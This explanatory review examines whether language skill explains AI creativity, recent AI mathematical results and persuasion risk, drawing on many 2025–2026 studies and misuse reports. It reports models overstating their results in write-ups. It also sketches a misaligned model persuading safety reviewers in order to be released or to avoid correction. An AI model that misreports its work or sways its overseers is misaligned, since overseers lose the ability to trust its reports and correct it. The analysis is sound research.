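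A narrow range of answers matters most when someone can make many attempts and keep the best. On the same programming test, one finished version solved 88% of problems on the first attempt and the other solved 81%. With 16 attempts, the first version solved 96% and the second 98%. An inventor who can easily check many ideas may therefore prefer the model that is less reliable on a single attempt.

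Because all these versions were the same size, post-training can evidently narrow a model's answers without an increase in scale. The Qwen2.5 models in CreativeBench had all been through post-training, so we can't tell from their results whether size itself reduces novelty or whether larger models just learn the preferred answers more thoroughly.

Models from different companies may also give similar answers to open questions. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that, among more than 70 models, individual models often repeated themselves and different models gave strikingly similar answers, sometimes in the same phrases. Asking several models may therefore add less variety than one might expect.

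*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) argues that much of this similarity comes from answering the same question. The original paper treated a similarity score above 0.8 as a sign of convergence, but 20% to 32% of answer pairs that gave different ideas for the same prompt also scored above 0.8. The original pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so the shared question does not explain all of the similarity. The critique also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied, and it did not settle whether the wider effect is real.

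### Whether language skill is the cause

Research on people links creativity to knowledge of concepts and the ability to search that knowledge. Liu and colleagues review studies in which creative people connected distant concepts more easily than others. One explanation is that their memories contain more associations, which makes unusual ones easier to reach. Another is that they are better at setting aside the obvious answer and continuing to look.

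Language can help with both knowledge and search. A relational word that applies in different fields can draw attention to a structure they share, such as one-way flow in blood vessels and traffic. But this help comes from knowing what words mean and how ideas connect, which is different from writing fluently. Many creativity tests also require written answers, so good writers may score higher simply because they describe their ideas better.

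Liu and colleagues suggest that models make distant associations easily because they were trained on so much text. A person encounters at most about 1.7 billion words by age 60, while three of the models in their experiment were trained on 15 to 18 trillion tokens. Like Hinton's remark about novels and Machiavelli, this explanation concerns what a model was trained on rather than how well it writes.

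None of these studies isolates linguistic skill, although Liu and colleagues come closest. They had o3 rewrite every idea as a product description of one or two sentences before anyone rated it. This removed most differences in style and length, and the models' ideas still won. The models also ranked in the same order in a pilot study without rewriting, so differences in prose probably had little effect on their ranking. The control is imperfect because o3 was also one of the models being compared and may have improved some ideas more than others.

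The other evidence supports the same conclusion. Olmo 3's wording became more varied as its stories became more alike, and QwQ-32B, which was trained for reasoning, was far more original than an ordinary model of the same size. But low novelty scores do not mean that models cannot produce anything new, since some have now solved open problems in mathematics.

To settle the question, researchers could train some of several copies of one pretrained model on excellent prose that contains no new information relevant to the tests. Readers would confirm that these copies wrote better than the rest, and researchers would use other tests to confirm that they knew no more and reasoned no better. Each copy would answer every creativity task many times, and a separate editor would rewrite all the ideas in the same plain style. People would then rate both versions.

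If the better writers kept their lead after the rewriting, language skill would have helped them find better ideas, but if they lost it, language skill would have improved only the presentation. Researchers could repeat the experiment at several model sizes, before and after post-training, to learn whether size or post-training narrows a model's answers. They should also give every model the same amount of computation instead of the same number of attempts, because an 8-billion-parameter model can write about nine answers with the computation a 70-billion-parameter model needs for one.

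## Whether discoveries in mathematics and research come from language ability

Open problems in mathematics are a harder test of inventiveness than thinking of new uses for a plastic bottle. A model cannot have memorised an answer that nobody has found, and a proof is either right or wrong. Since May 2026, language models have solved many such problems, some decades old. They have done worse at research whose quality a computer cannot check.

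### New results in mathematics

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and each solution averaged about three hours of computation. The model therefore solved or made progress on about one problem in eleven.

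One of the results concerns multiplying two square tables of numbers, which takes up much of the world's computing time. For tables with *n* rows, the best previous methods needed roughly *n*^2.37 steps, and the new bound is *n*^2.25. With a million rows, the change in the exponent alone implies about a fifth as many steps, but nobody has yet found a case where the new method is faster in practice.

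Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and thought only seven were relevant.

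On 26 October, OpenAI published a proof by one of its models of the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. Waves can focus very sharply, but the conjecture holds that they do so only briefly. Veja's *Entenda anúncio da OpenAI, criadora do ChatGPT* explains that mathematicians had proved this for two spatial dimensions in 2019. The model proved it for any number of dimensions. Its proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room a needle needs to turn in every direction. Mathematicians had settled that conjecture in three dimensions only in 2025. According to Yang (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破*, the central step was a new auxiliary equation that the model constructed.

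### What was new in the invariant subspace paper

On 2 December, Anthropic released a paper, credited to an internal Claude model, that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns bounded operators, which are rules that move every vector in a space while respecting addition and scaling, and never stretch a vector by more than a fixed factor. An invariant subspace is a line, a plane or a larger flat piece through the origin that the operator maps into itself.

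Such a piece always exists in a space with finitely many complex dimensions. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) explains that every operator there has an eigenvector, a vector that the operator only multiplies by a number, so the line through that vector stays in place. Mathematicians wanted to know whether the same holds in an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, which has infinitely many coordinates but keeps the ordinary notions of length and angle. The subspace must be closed, meaning that it contains the limits of its own sequences, and can't be just the zero vector or the whole space.

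If an operator *T* has no such subspace, then for every nonzero vector *x*, sums of multiples of *x*, *Tx*, *T*²*x* and so on can come as close as one likes to any vector in the space. If this failed for some *x*, the vectors those sums could approach would themselves form an invariant subspace.

Claude built an operator with no invariant subspace. Chip.pl's *Claude rzuca wyzwanie matematyce* (2026) describes how the construction starts from finite blocks on which the operator is nilpotent, meaning that applying it enough times turns every vector into zero. For example, the operator that sends (*a*, *b*, *c*) to (0, *a*, *b*) gives zero after three applications. Every finite stage has eigenvectors and therefore invariant subspaces, as this example does. The construction joins larger and larger blocks and adds small perturbations, chosen so that the stages converge to a limit. Only this limit,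 on the infinite-dimensional space, has no invariant subspace.

Per Enflo and Charles Read built similar operators in the 1980s, but on Banach spaces, which have lengths but not necessarily angles. The new step was a way of coupling the blocks that works in a Hilbert space. For *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), Go Check Yourself rebuilt the Lean proof from its source files, ran it through three proof checkers, and confirmed that the formal statement concerns Hilbert spaces. The model found the argument, and Anthropic's researchers read it and improved its presentation.

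### Research without a proof checker

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently devised and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better but did not fully match the human method. Because they already knew of that method, their results provide little evidence about models' ability to invent.

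Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents questions from two unpublished submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing resources to review the literature, write the code, run the experiments and produce a paper. The original researchers scored the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections, according to R&D World's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*. The researchers may have been hard on rival answers to their own questions, and two papers are a small sample. Kirgis and colleagues report that the agents misjudged what was worth publishing, responded unimaginatively when a design fell short, backed out of dead ends poorly, managed their resources badly and drifted from their instructions, but clumsy English is not among the faults they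 list.

The results were more favourable in a third study, *TasteVal* (October 2026). Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Opus 5.5 design experiments and draw conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. The model used experimental computation 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts, and this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Models already wrote fluent prose in December 2025, so better prose is unlikely to have caused such fast progress.

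The studies are compatible. Measuring efficiency requires a score for progress, and a researcher with a score can tell after each experiment whether to continue. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested also had to judge whether a finding was interesting, which they could not determine from a score.

*Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026) introduces a way to measure how far models are from having researchers' ideas unaided. A model tries to work out the central idea of a paper it has not seen by asking multiple-choice questions, and it gives each possible answer a probability in advance. A second model, which knows the paper, picks the answer. If the first model gave that answer probability *p*, the answer counts as −log₂ *p* bits of help, so an answer given a probability of one half counts as one bit and an answer given one in a thousand counts as about ten. A model that needs *K*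 bits in total would reach the idea without help with a probability of at least 2^−*K*.

On 87 prominent machine learning papers from May to September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the lowest median bit count of the five models, at 69.9. At that median, the model has at least about a 1 in 10²¹ chance of reaching a paper's idea. The true chance may be far higher, because many lines of thought can lead to the same idea. A model may also have other good ideas that match no paper on the list.

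In the same study, the Chinese model GLM 5.3 needed a median of 102 bits to recover the essence of an idea but 1,147 bits to reproduce a summary of it word for word. Most of the bits therefore went to details other than the central idea, and a model could become much better at predicting those details without coming any closer to the idea. However, when Wen and colleagues compared GLM 5.3 with its predecessor, they found that post-training could substantially reduce the number of bits needed.

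### Good writing mistaken for invention

Both models in Epoch AI's experiment overstated their results in their write-ups, so someone who read only those would have credited the models with larger discoveries than they had made. Epoch AI caught the error by measuring the gain and comparing it with the human one. When nobody can measure the gain, readers may have only a confident report to go by.

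Two older experiments show that experts can make a similar mistake even without boastful prose. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si and colleagues recruited more than 100 researchers in language processing to write or review research ideas. The reviewers judged a model's ideas more novel than the experts' ideas. A model had first put all the ideas into the same writing style, so polish cannot easily explain the preference. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers then carried out randomly assigned ideas, spending more than 100 hours on each. Once reviewers saw the results, the model's ideas dropped further in score than the human ones and lost their lead. The models are now old and their scores out of date, but the method is still sound, because an idea that sounds new on paper may not work when tested.

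People can overstate a model's work as well. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had found existing papers that solved them, which the person who maintains the problem list had missed, as SoylentNews recounts. Finding those papers was useful, but the manager's wording implied that GPT-5 had solved the problems itself.

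Readers can also dismiss a real discovery because it is badly written. Roland Bauerschmidt, a mathematician at New York University, described some of OpenAI's October manuscripts as AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him, Infobae reports. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen describes a manuscript, accompanied by a Lean proof, that dwells on routine preparation and then introduces the crucial step deep in the text, as if it were obvious. Such writing normally makes him suspect that an author is hiding something, but this proof was correct.

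Yuen's example shows that a model can make a discovery and explain it badly. It doesn't show that the model lacks linguistic skill, since Yuen thought a couple more prompts might have cleaned up the text. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes another batch of ten results, produced in separate stages. The model found the solutions, people prepared the manuscripts with its help, and the model then formalized the arguments in Lean. The quality of the final manuscripts therefore didn't affect whether the model found the proofs.

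The Jacobian conjecture is an even simpler example, because the discovery was a formula short enough for one social media post. The conjecture concerns maps that move points according to polynomial formulas. If a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map does not crush or fold the space near any point. The conjecture held that another polynomial map could always undo such a map. SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula* explains that in July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample in more than two dimensions.

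Minimaxir (2026), a blogger, then asked a range of models whether the formula was valid. Seven confirmed it with a proof, and five claimed it was invalid because the determinant was not constant. The blogger did not know enough mathematics to find the flaw in their arguments. All twelve could write a plausible proof, so fluency did not show which models were right, but calculating the determinant would have.

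### Checkable answers, longer reasoning and more computation

If fluent language did not drive these discoveries, training on problems with checkable answers is an obvious candidate. In this kind of post-training, a model makes many attempts at a problem with a known answer, and a program marks the answers without anyone having to rate the prose. Training then makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. In creativity tests, QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason, was much more original than an ordinary model of the same size.

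Such training does not have to be aimed at research mathematics. OpenAI reports that the model that disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026 was a general-purpose reasoning model with no special training for mathematics. It could still have learned to reason largely from school and competition problems or from programming, where answers are easy to check.

The unit distance result also best shows what a model needed to succeed. The problem is to find how many pairs, among a given number of points on a flat sheet, can be exactly one unit apart. In 1946 Erdős conjectured that a certain grid was close to the best possible arrangement. The model found a better one, which by one estimate gains about 1% more pairs each time the number of points doubles. It used algebraic number theory, keeping the scale fixed and moving to richer and richer number systems instead of taking ever larger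 pieces of one system.

The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* reports what the mathematician Thomas Bloom thinks a person would have needed to do to find the proof: spend serious time on the problem, bet that Erdős was wrong and attempt a disproof, think of moving the construction into other number systems, and know a specialised branch of number theory well. Bloom credits the model with great patience and wide technical knowledge. The model got that knowledge from reading, which required understanding language, but writing better sentences would not have met any of the four requirements.

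Some mathematicians doubt that this is very creative. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford told AFP that AI extends what people can prove without widening the range of ideas, according to La Nación's *Si la IA resuelve por sí sola problemas complejos*. The unit distance proof did use old tools, and only their use in plane geometry was new. But inventiveness requires only novelty and correctness, and a new combination of tools that settles an 80-year-old question has both. The new auxiliary equation in the local smoothing proof is also hard to describe as an old tool.

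More computation helps most when a checker is available. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt. In 300 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A researcher using the proof checker Lean can pick out a correct proof automatically. Without a checker, the researcher would have 300 plausible manuscripts, about three of them correct, and no quick way to tell which. This may largely explain why models do so well in mathematics and so unevenly in open-ended research.

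The amount of computation used varies enormously. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI used roughly 10,000 agents, at a cost of "millions of dollars", for its September solution of a case of the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids. Finding solutions to the ten problems in the other batch cost about $2,000 at the company's public prices. Heavy spending is therefore not always necessary, and it didn't replace human groundwork in the Navier-Stokes case. Benjamin Antieau, a mathematician at Northwestern University, pointed out that the proof followed an approach that others had been developing for years.

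Models have also become better at noticing their own failures. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math breakthrough might also mean AI is getting better* reports that a Stanford professor sent OpenAI the same unsolved problem after each release of a reasoning model and kept getting wrong solutions, until a 2025 model replied that it had no answer. This is one person's experience with one problem, but self-checking matters in long arguments because a single undetected error can invalidate everything that follows. Mowshowitz notes that the October model spent much of its effort on verification.

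### Whether reasoning can do without language

In *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (2024), Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson argue that people do not need language to reason, since the stroke patients mentioned earlier lost their language but could still reason. Some people with severe aphasia, or loss of language, can even work out what another person believes. In a 2005 study by Rosemary Varley and colleagues, three men who could no longer use grammar to tell who did what to whom in a sentence could still solve sums with brackets, where the order of operations matters just as much. Conversely, some people speak fluently despite serious difficulties with reasoning.

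Fedorenko and colleagues add that languages look like codes built for communication. Common words tend to be short, for example, which saves speakers effort. They accept that language is very useful for passing on knowledge. The people with aphasia had learned arithmetic before their strokes, largely from other people's words. So the evidence shows that an adult can reason without language, but not how much a child could learn without it.

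This argument is weaker when applied to language models, because a person with aphasia has other parts of the brain to reason with, whereas a language model reasons largely by writing. It does a limited amount of computation for each token, which then becomes part of the input for the next. Writing out the steps gives it more computation and a place to keep intermediate results. Anthropic reports that Claude's new bound concerning the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, a central object in number theory, took 31 million tokens of output over two sessions. At three quarters of a word per token, that is more text than 200 novels. The model could not have done this work without the ability to produce and follow text.

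The reply shows that reasoning in these models depends on text, but not that the text must be well written. A mathematician's scrap paper is full of abbreviations and crossed-out lines, and it works as long as its owner can follow it. Machine discovery doesn't always require words, either. Anima Anandkumar's team at Caltech solved a simplified form of the Navier-Stokes problem with a neural network that combines data with physical laws and is not a language model, though designing it took considerable human creativity. Present evidence suggests that today's general-purpose models need language as a tool, and that their recent gains came mostly from post-training and computation, which enabled them to do more with it.

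Nobody has yet separated these causes in a single experiment. Such an experiment would compare four copies of one pretrained model. One would be trained further on excellent prose, one on problems with checkable answers, one on both, and one on neither. Each would attempt the same open problems with a small and a large reasoning budget, and only proofs verified in Lean would count. About 700 problems would be enough to detect a rise in the share solved from 10% to 15%. The copies would also try to match recent human research methods that they had not seen, as in Epoch AI's test, and researchers would score them on the measured gain without reading the write-ups.

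Language skill would be helping models to invent if training on prose raised the number of proofs, but not if only the checkable problems and the larger budget did. The researchers could then train the best copy to reason in ungrammatical shorthand of the same length. If its results fell sharply, that would mean models need well-formed language to think, and if they didn't fall at all, that would mean the words had served mainly as memory.

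## Whether the evidence justifies concern about highly capable models

For a persuasive model to do harm outside an experiment, somebody has to use it for a harmful purpose, or the model has to pursue a goal that its developers never intended. It then has to reach people, hold their attention, change their minds for long enough to matter, and get them to act. Most of the experiments described so far measured only how far opinions moved during a conversation that researchers paid people to have.

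The case for concern starts with strong results. Models have out-argued champion debaters, audiences have mostly failed to notice false claims, and a conversation costs a few cents to generate. Bailey and Torres (2025) note in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that American campaigns spent $1.9 billion on online advertising in the 2024 election cycle, and they expect cheap chatbots to help campaigns with little money compete. Chatbots would also lower costs for covert influence operations.

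Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts that models persuade well but calls persuasiveness the "easy" part in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026). He argues that getting someone's attention is harder, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. If he is right, more persuasive models help with the step where improvement is least needed.

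### Operations that companies caught in 2026

Many people want to misuse models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, and OpenAI published similar reports in June, August and October. Both companies rate the reach of influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which the Brookings Institution published. The scale runs from Category One, for activity on a single platform that spread no further, to Category Six.

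| Operation | Main use of the model | Category |
|---|---|---|
| French advertising agency with about 70 fake news sites | Writing and rewriting at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages | Two |
| Turkish company's platform for influencing Malaysian voters | Building and running a network of about 1,000 fake accounts | Two |
| Russian promotion of a supposed think tank, the International Burke Institute | Writing comments and posts | Low Three |
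| Russian-run radio operation in the Central African Republic | Writing scripts, posts and staff contracts | Four |
| Russian front organisations in Latin America | Writing internal reports for superiors | Five |

The operation with the widest reach used ChatGPT mainly for paperwork. According to WXXI News' *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), Russian operatives posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked some schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement had sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. After a Polish news report on one event, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban on Bandera's supporters. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that this was the first Category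 Five operation OpenAI had disrupted. The operatives had also recruited local researchers, who apparently did not know whom they were working for.

Fluent text alone had much less effect. Most of the French agency's articles drew little visible response, and OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) found no meaningful spread of a Chinese campaign against American data centres beyond the campaign's own accounts. Anthropic found that material reached the widest genuine audiences where state media distributed it by radio, satellite and television. Better prose cannot supply the audience that an established outlet already has.

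Linguistic skill did help operators hide. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) concerns the accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute. Avcıoğlu's *OpenAI shuts down Russia-linked ChatGPT accounts over ‘covert influence campaign’* (2026) reports that their operators asked ChatGPT to remove clues that they were Russian speakers. The threshold view predicts this benefit. The institute's supposed scholarship needed even less skill, since 34 of the 36 articles that OpenAI checked had been copied from elsewhere.

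These cases may make influence operations look weaker than they are. Companies can report only what they catch, and Anthropic sometimes catches an operation before it has built an audience. Neither company can watch someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer. Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* adds that a network with a website, a brand and ready-made experts can wait quietly for an election or a crisis. Some of the Telegram channels linked to the institute already had between 10,000 and 20,000 subscribers.

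The Breakout Scale measures how far material spreads, so even a Category Five rating doesn't show that anybody changed their mind. None of Anthropic's influence cases involved its most capable model classes, Fable and Mythos. Stronger safeguards may have kept propagandists away from those models, or they may not have needed them.

### What attention costs

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated that reaching and persuading a voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot, compared with $100 through traditional advertising. (Simon cites the published range, $48 to $75.) Chatbots look cheaper, but the comparison depends almost entirely on one assumption.

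Their calculation starts from a survey experiment on lower college tuition for illegal immigrants. A chatbot and a three-minute video each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points five weeks later. If *c* is the cost of one viewing or conversation, *e* is the lasting effect in the survey and *s* is the share of that effect that survives in ordinary life, then

cost per persuaded voter = *c* / (*e* × *s*).

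For advertising, the team used a price of 5 cents per viewing, based on what practitioners told them about the 2024 election. They asked 12 experts how much of a survey effect would remain when people saw the video as a YouTube advertisement. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. The team used the lowest answer, 1%, so the cost came to 0.05/(0.05 × 0.01), or $100.

For chatbots, they assumed that the whole effect would survive. They spent $199.74 on Facebook and Instagram ads inviting people to chat, which produced 55 conversations at $3.68 each, including the cost of running the model. Dividing $3.68 by 0.05 gives $74. Offering people a dollar to chat lowered that figure to $53. The lowest figure, $48, comes from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay and a conversation costs about $2.39.

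Changing the assumptions can reverse the result.

| Assumption | Advertisement | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements keep 1% of their effect, chatbots keep all of it | $100 | $48 to $74 |
| The same, but at the prices Google lists for the advertisements | $5 to $16 | $48 to $74 |
| Advertisements keep 14%, chatbots keep all of their effect | $7 | $48 to $74 |
| Both keep 14% | $7 | about $340 to $530 |

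The last row probably underestimates chatbots, because someone who types a reply is at least paying attention. But by the experts' median estimate, advertising costs less per persuaded voter even if chatbots are as effective outside the survey as in it. A model with three times the lasting effect, 15 points, would still cost $16 to $25 per persuaded voter. Chen and colleagues call their choice of 1% conservative, which makes sense if the aim is to avoid understating the danger from chatbots. They also write of "votes", although the experiment measured support for a tuition policy, and people can change their minds about tuition without changing how they vote.

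It is also hard to reach many people with chatbots. Fewer than 1% of the people who saw the team's paid invitation (73 of 8,253) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a chatbot that talked to all of them would persuade about 5,500. The team concluded that chatbots did not yet pose a substantially greater threat of mass persuasion than existing methods, but that this could change as more people used them.

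Ben Tappin, who worked on several of the persuasion experiments, argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (2025) that a message's total effect is the number of people it reaches multiplied by its effect on each. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but a very persuasive message is rarely tens of times as persuasive as an average one. For example, a message that persuades 3% of a thousand readers changes 30 minds, while one that persuades 1% of a hundred thousand changes a thousand. A propagandist would therefore usually gain more from a popular channel than from a more persuasive model.

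### Models that already have people's attention

Simon's argument from attention applies mainly to outsiders who have to find an audience. It is much weaker for a company that runs a popular chatbot, or for a misaligned model inside the chatbot, because users start the conversations themselves. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate of 121 million daily users across six major chatbots in March 2025. If a chatbot pushed its users towards an opinion, the cost of attracting them would be close to zero.

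In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) looked for persuasion in conversations where the user hadn't asked for it. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, answered 40 questions from Reddit forums on politics, marketing, mental health and simple explanations of difficult subjects. The conversations were simulated, with a separate prompt generating the user's messages in one of 15 styles, such as arguing or venting. Gemini 2.5 Flash, itself one of the five models, searched the replies for 40 persuasion techniques. It found at least one in 99.96% of the models' replies (7,654 of 7,657), compared with 63.4% of popular human comments on the same questions.

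The most common persuasive technique in the audit was the logical appeal, which appeared in 68.9% of the models' replies and 22.6% of the human ones. A reply that recommends a later train because it is cheaper would probably count. Many people want reasons when they ask for advice, so the audit partly measured how fully the models answered. Emotional techniques were more common in conversations about mental health, where 53.1% of replies contained encouragement. Because the users were simulated, the audit could not test whether these techniques would change a real person's mind. The models did offer reasons and framing without being told to persuade, so a deliberate bias would be hard for a user to notice.

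Engineers and safety reviewers who oversee AI have to read what models write, so a misaligned model would not need to compete for their attention. Persuading a few of them might be enough to get it released or to avoid a correction. Suppose that each of five reviewers has a 10% chance of accepting a misleading safety report. If they judge independently and decide by majority, they will accept the report less than 1% of the time. If all five rely on the same persuasive summary, they may make the same mistake, and the risk could approach 10%.

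Unlike participants in the persuasion experiments, reviewers can run tests, inspect records and take longer than fourteen minutes. The experiments used members of the public, so they are weak evidence of how easily trained reviewers are persuaded. But they do suggest that checking a model's measurable claims before reading its argument is a sensible precaution.

### Lasting changes of opinion

Political advertising offers a long record of what professional persuaders achieve. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (2020), tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign on 34,000 Americans. In each of 29 weeks, they randomly assigned people to watch either campaign advertisements or one for car insurance, then asked them what they thought of the candidates and how they would vote.

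The average advertisement moved opinion of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, or about 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 100. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero. The team also looked for circumstances in which advertising worked much better, but the effects were similarly small for attacks and promotions, for early and late advertisements, and among Democrats and Republicans.

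The advertising results are evidence against the idea that the right words, aimed at the right people, would move voters dramatically. Dozens of professionally made advertisements covered a range of messages, and none stood out beyond what chance would produce. A model might still find approaches that no advertiser has tried. Conversations can also answer a person's objections, and some of the chatbots described earlier moved opinion on policy by far more than 1.2 points. But in the American election experiment, where voters already knew the candidates, the two sides' chatbots left people only 2.9 points apart. Bailey and Torres note that the pro-Harris chatbot did move likely Trump voters by 3.9 points.

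*Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* argues that a small average effect can hide larger effects on targeted groups. It cites a large field experiment in which a social media campaign had no average effect on turnout but affected particular subgroups differently. Coppock and colleagues compared only broad groups, such as supporters of each party, so their study cannot rule out larger effects on narrower ones. An effect of less than a percentage point could also decide a close election if it lasted and the other side's campaign did not cancel it.

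Much of a conversation's persuasive effect fades over time. The chatbot effect that Chen and colleagues measured fell from 13 points to 5 in five weeks, and in the later contest with expert humans, the models' effect shrank by about 85% within ten months. An operation trying to change a vote would therefore do best to reach people shortly before polling day, or to keep talking to them.

### From opinion to action

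A model's ability to change people's opinions matters less if they don't act on them. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 14,779 British adults talked with a model for about seven minutes. The researchers instructed the models to persuade participants to sign a real petition without revealing that aim. The petitions covered subjects from nuclear disarmament to the treatment of pigs. A signature counted only if the participant entered their name and email address on a separate page and agreed to receive messages from the organisation behind the petition.

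In the first experiment, people who had talked about the petition were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign it than people who had talked about a neutral topic. In the second, which used newer models and different instructions, the difference was 19.7 points. Participants in the first experiment also gave the organisation about 8 pence more of their bonus.

Surprisingly, the conversations that changed the most opinions did not produce the most signatures. The first experiment tested five models in three kinds of conversation. Across the 15 combinations, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing was 0.05. Across the eight strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures.

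| Strategy in the second experiment | Increase in signing |
|---|---|
| All the strategies together, with the model free to choose | 23.7 points |
| Planning when, where and how to act | 21.2 points |
| Moving from small commitments to larger ones | 20.6 points |
| Facts and evidence about the issue | 16.2 points |

Hackenburg and colleagues explain the difference by distinguishing persuasion from mobilisation. The conversations changed opinions mostly among people who had not supported the petition, but increased signing mostly among those who already did. Someone who has always wanted more protection for trees needs a reason to fill in the form today rather than statistics about woodland, and signing it doesn't change their opinion. A check suggested that this pattern did not arise merely because supporters were already at the top of the opinion scale.

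The low correlations are less certain than the paper's summary implies. With 15 combinations, a true correlation of about 0.5 could plausibly produce an observed one of 0.05, and with eight strategies the uncertainty is greater. The effects on signing were also fairly similar across strategies, which makes any correlation harder to detect. The randomised comparison of instructions provides stronger evidence. Asking for facts increased opinion change in both experiments but gave no advantage in signing in either.

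Claim density may therefore explain why models change opinions but not how they get people to act. Safety tests that measure only opinions could miss a model that is very good at recruiting people who already sympathise with a cause. However, the results do not support linguistic skill as the explanation, because they were broadly similar across models as different as GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6, and all eight strategies worked. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle may be getting people to engage at all.

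Signing a petition also takes little effort, and these participants were being paid to listen. The experiment shows that a short conversation can affect real behaviour, but joining a violent group or refusing a vaccine is a far bigger step than typing an email address.

### Small models and the limits of a capability threshold

Rules that cover only the most capable models would miss part of this risk, because developers can train small models to persuade. In the British experiments, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters was as persuasive as GPT-4o when a second model selected its replies. Anyone can download the small model and run it at home, so no company can cut off a user's access.

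Collecting the 56,283 conversations that trained the selecting model would still cost about $135,000 at the Prolific price of $2.39 each. A government or a well-funded campaign could afford that more easily than an individual could. The selecting model was a version of GPT-4o, so restrictions on large models might slow such a project without preventing it.

A good reply is that capable models can do more than write. An influence campaign also requires choosing targets, managing false identities, publishing material and changing course when something fails. If one model could do all of this, a single person could run an operation that now needs a staff. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a set of notes on Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, reports that the model was more capable than its predecessors but still needed substantial human direction for most steps. Anthropic's later test of a newer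 model was inconclusive.

The misuse cases show how far partial automation has already gone. The Malaysian platform combined census data with millions of voter records to target all 222 parliamentary constituencies, and gave each fake account a period of ordinary-looking activity before using it. Automation produced accounts and articles, but Anthropic found no evidence that the platform's material had spread into real communities.

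The reply therefore justifies special attention to capable models because of their planning and autonomy, but it doesn't support the claim that better writing makes them dangerous. Measures against false accounts, front organisations and hidden sponsors have the advantage of applying whichever model wrote the text.

### How official documents treat persuasion

OpenAI and Google DeepMind treat persuasion differently in their safety frameworks. OpenAI removed it from the tracked categories of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, and now relies on rules for its models' behaviour, investigations of misuse and limits on political campaigning. Google DeepMind added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. That level covers models that someone could use to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings.

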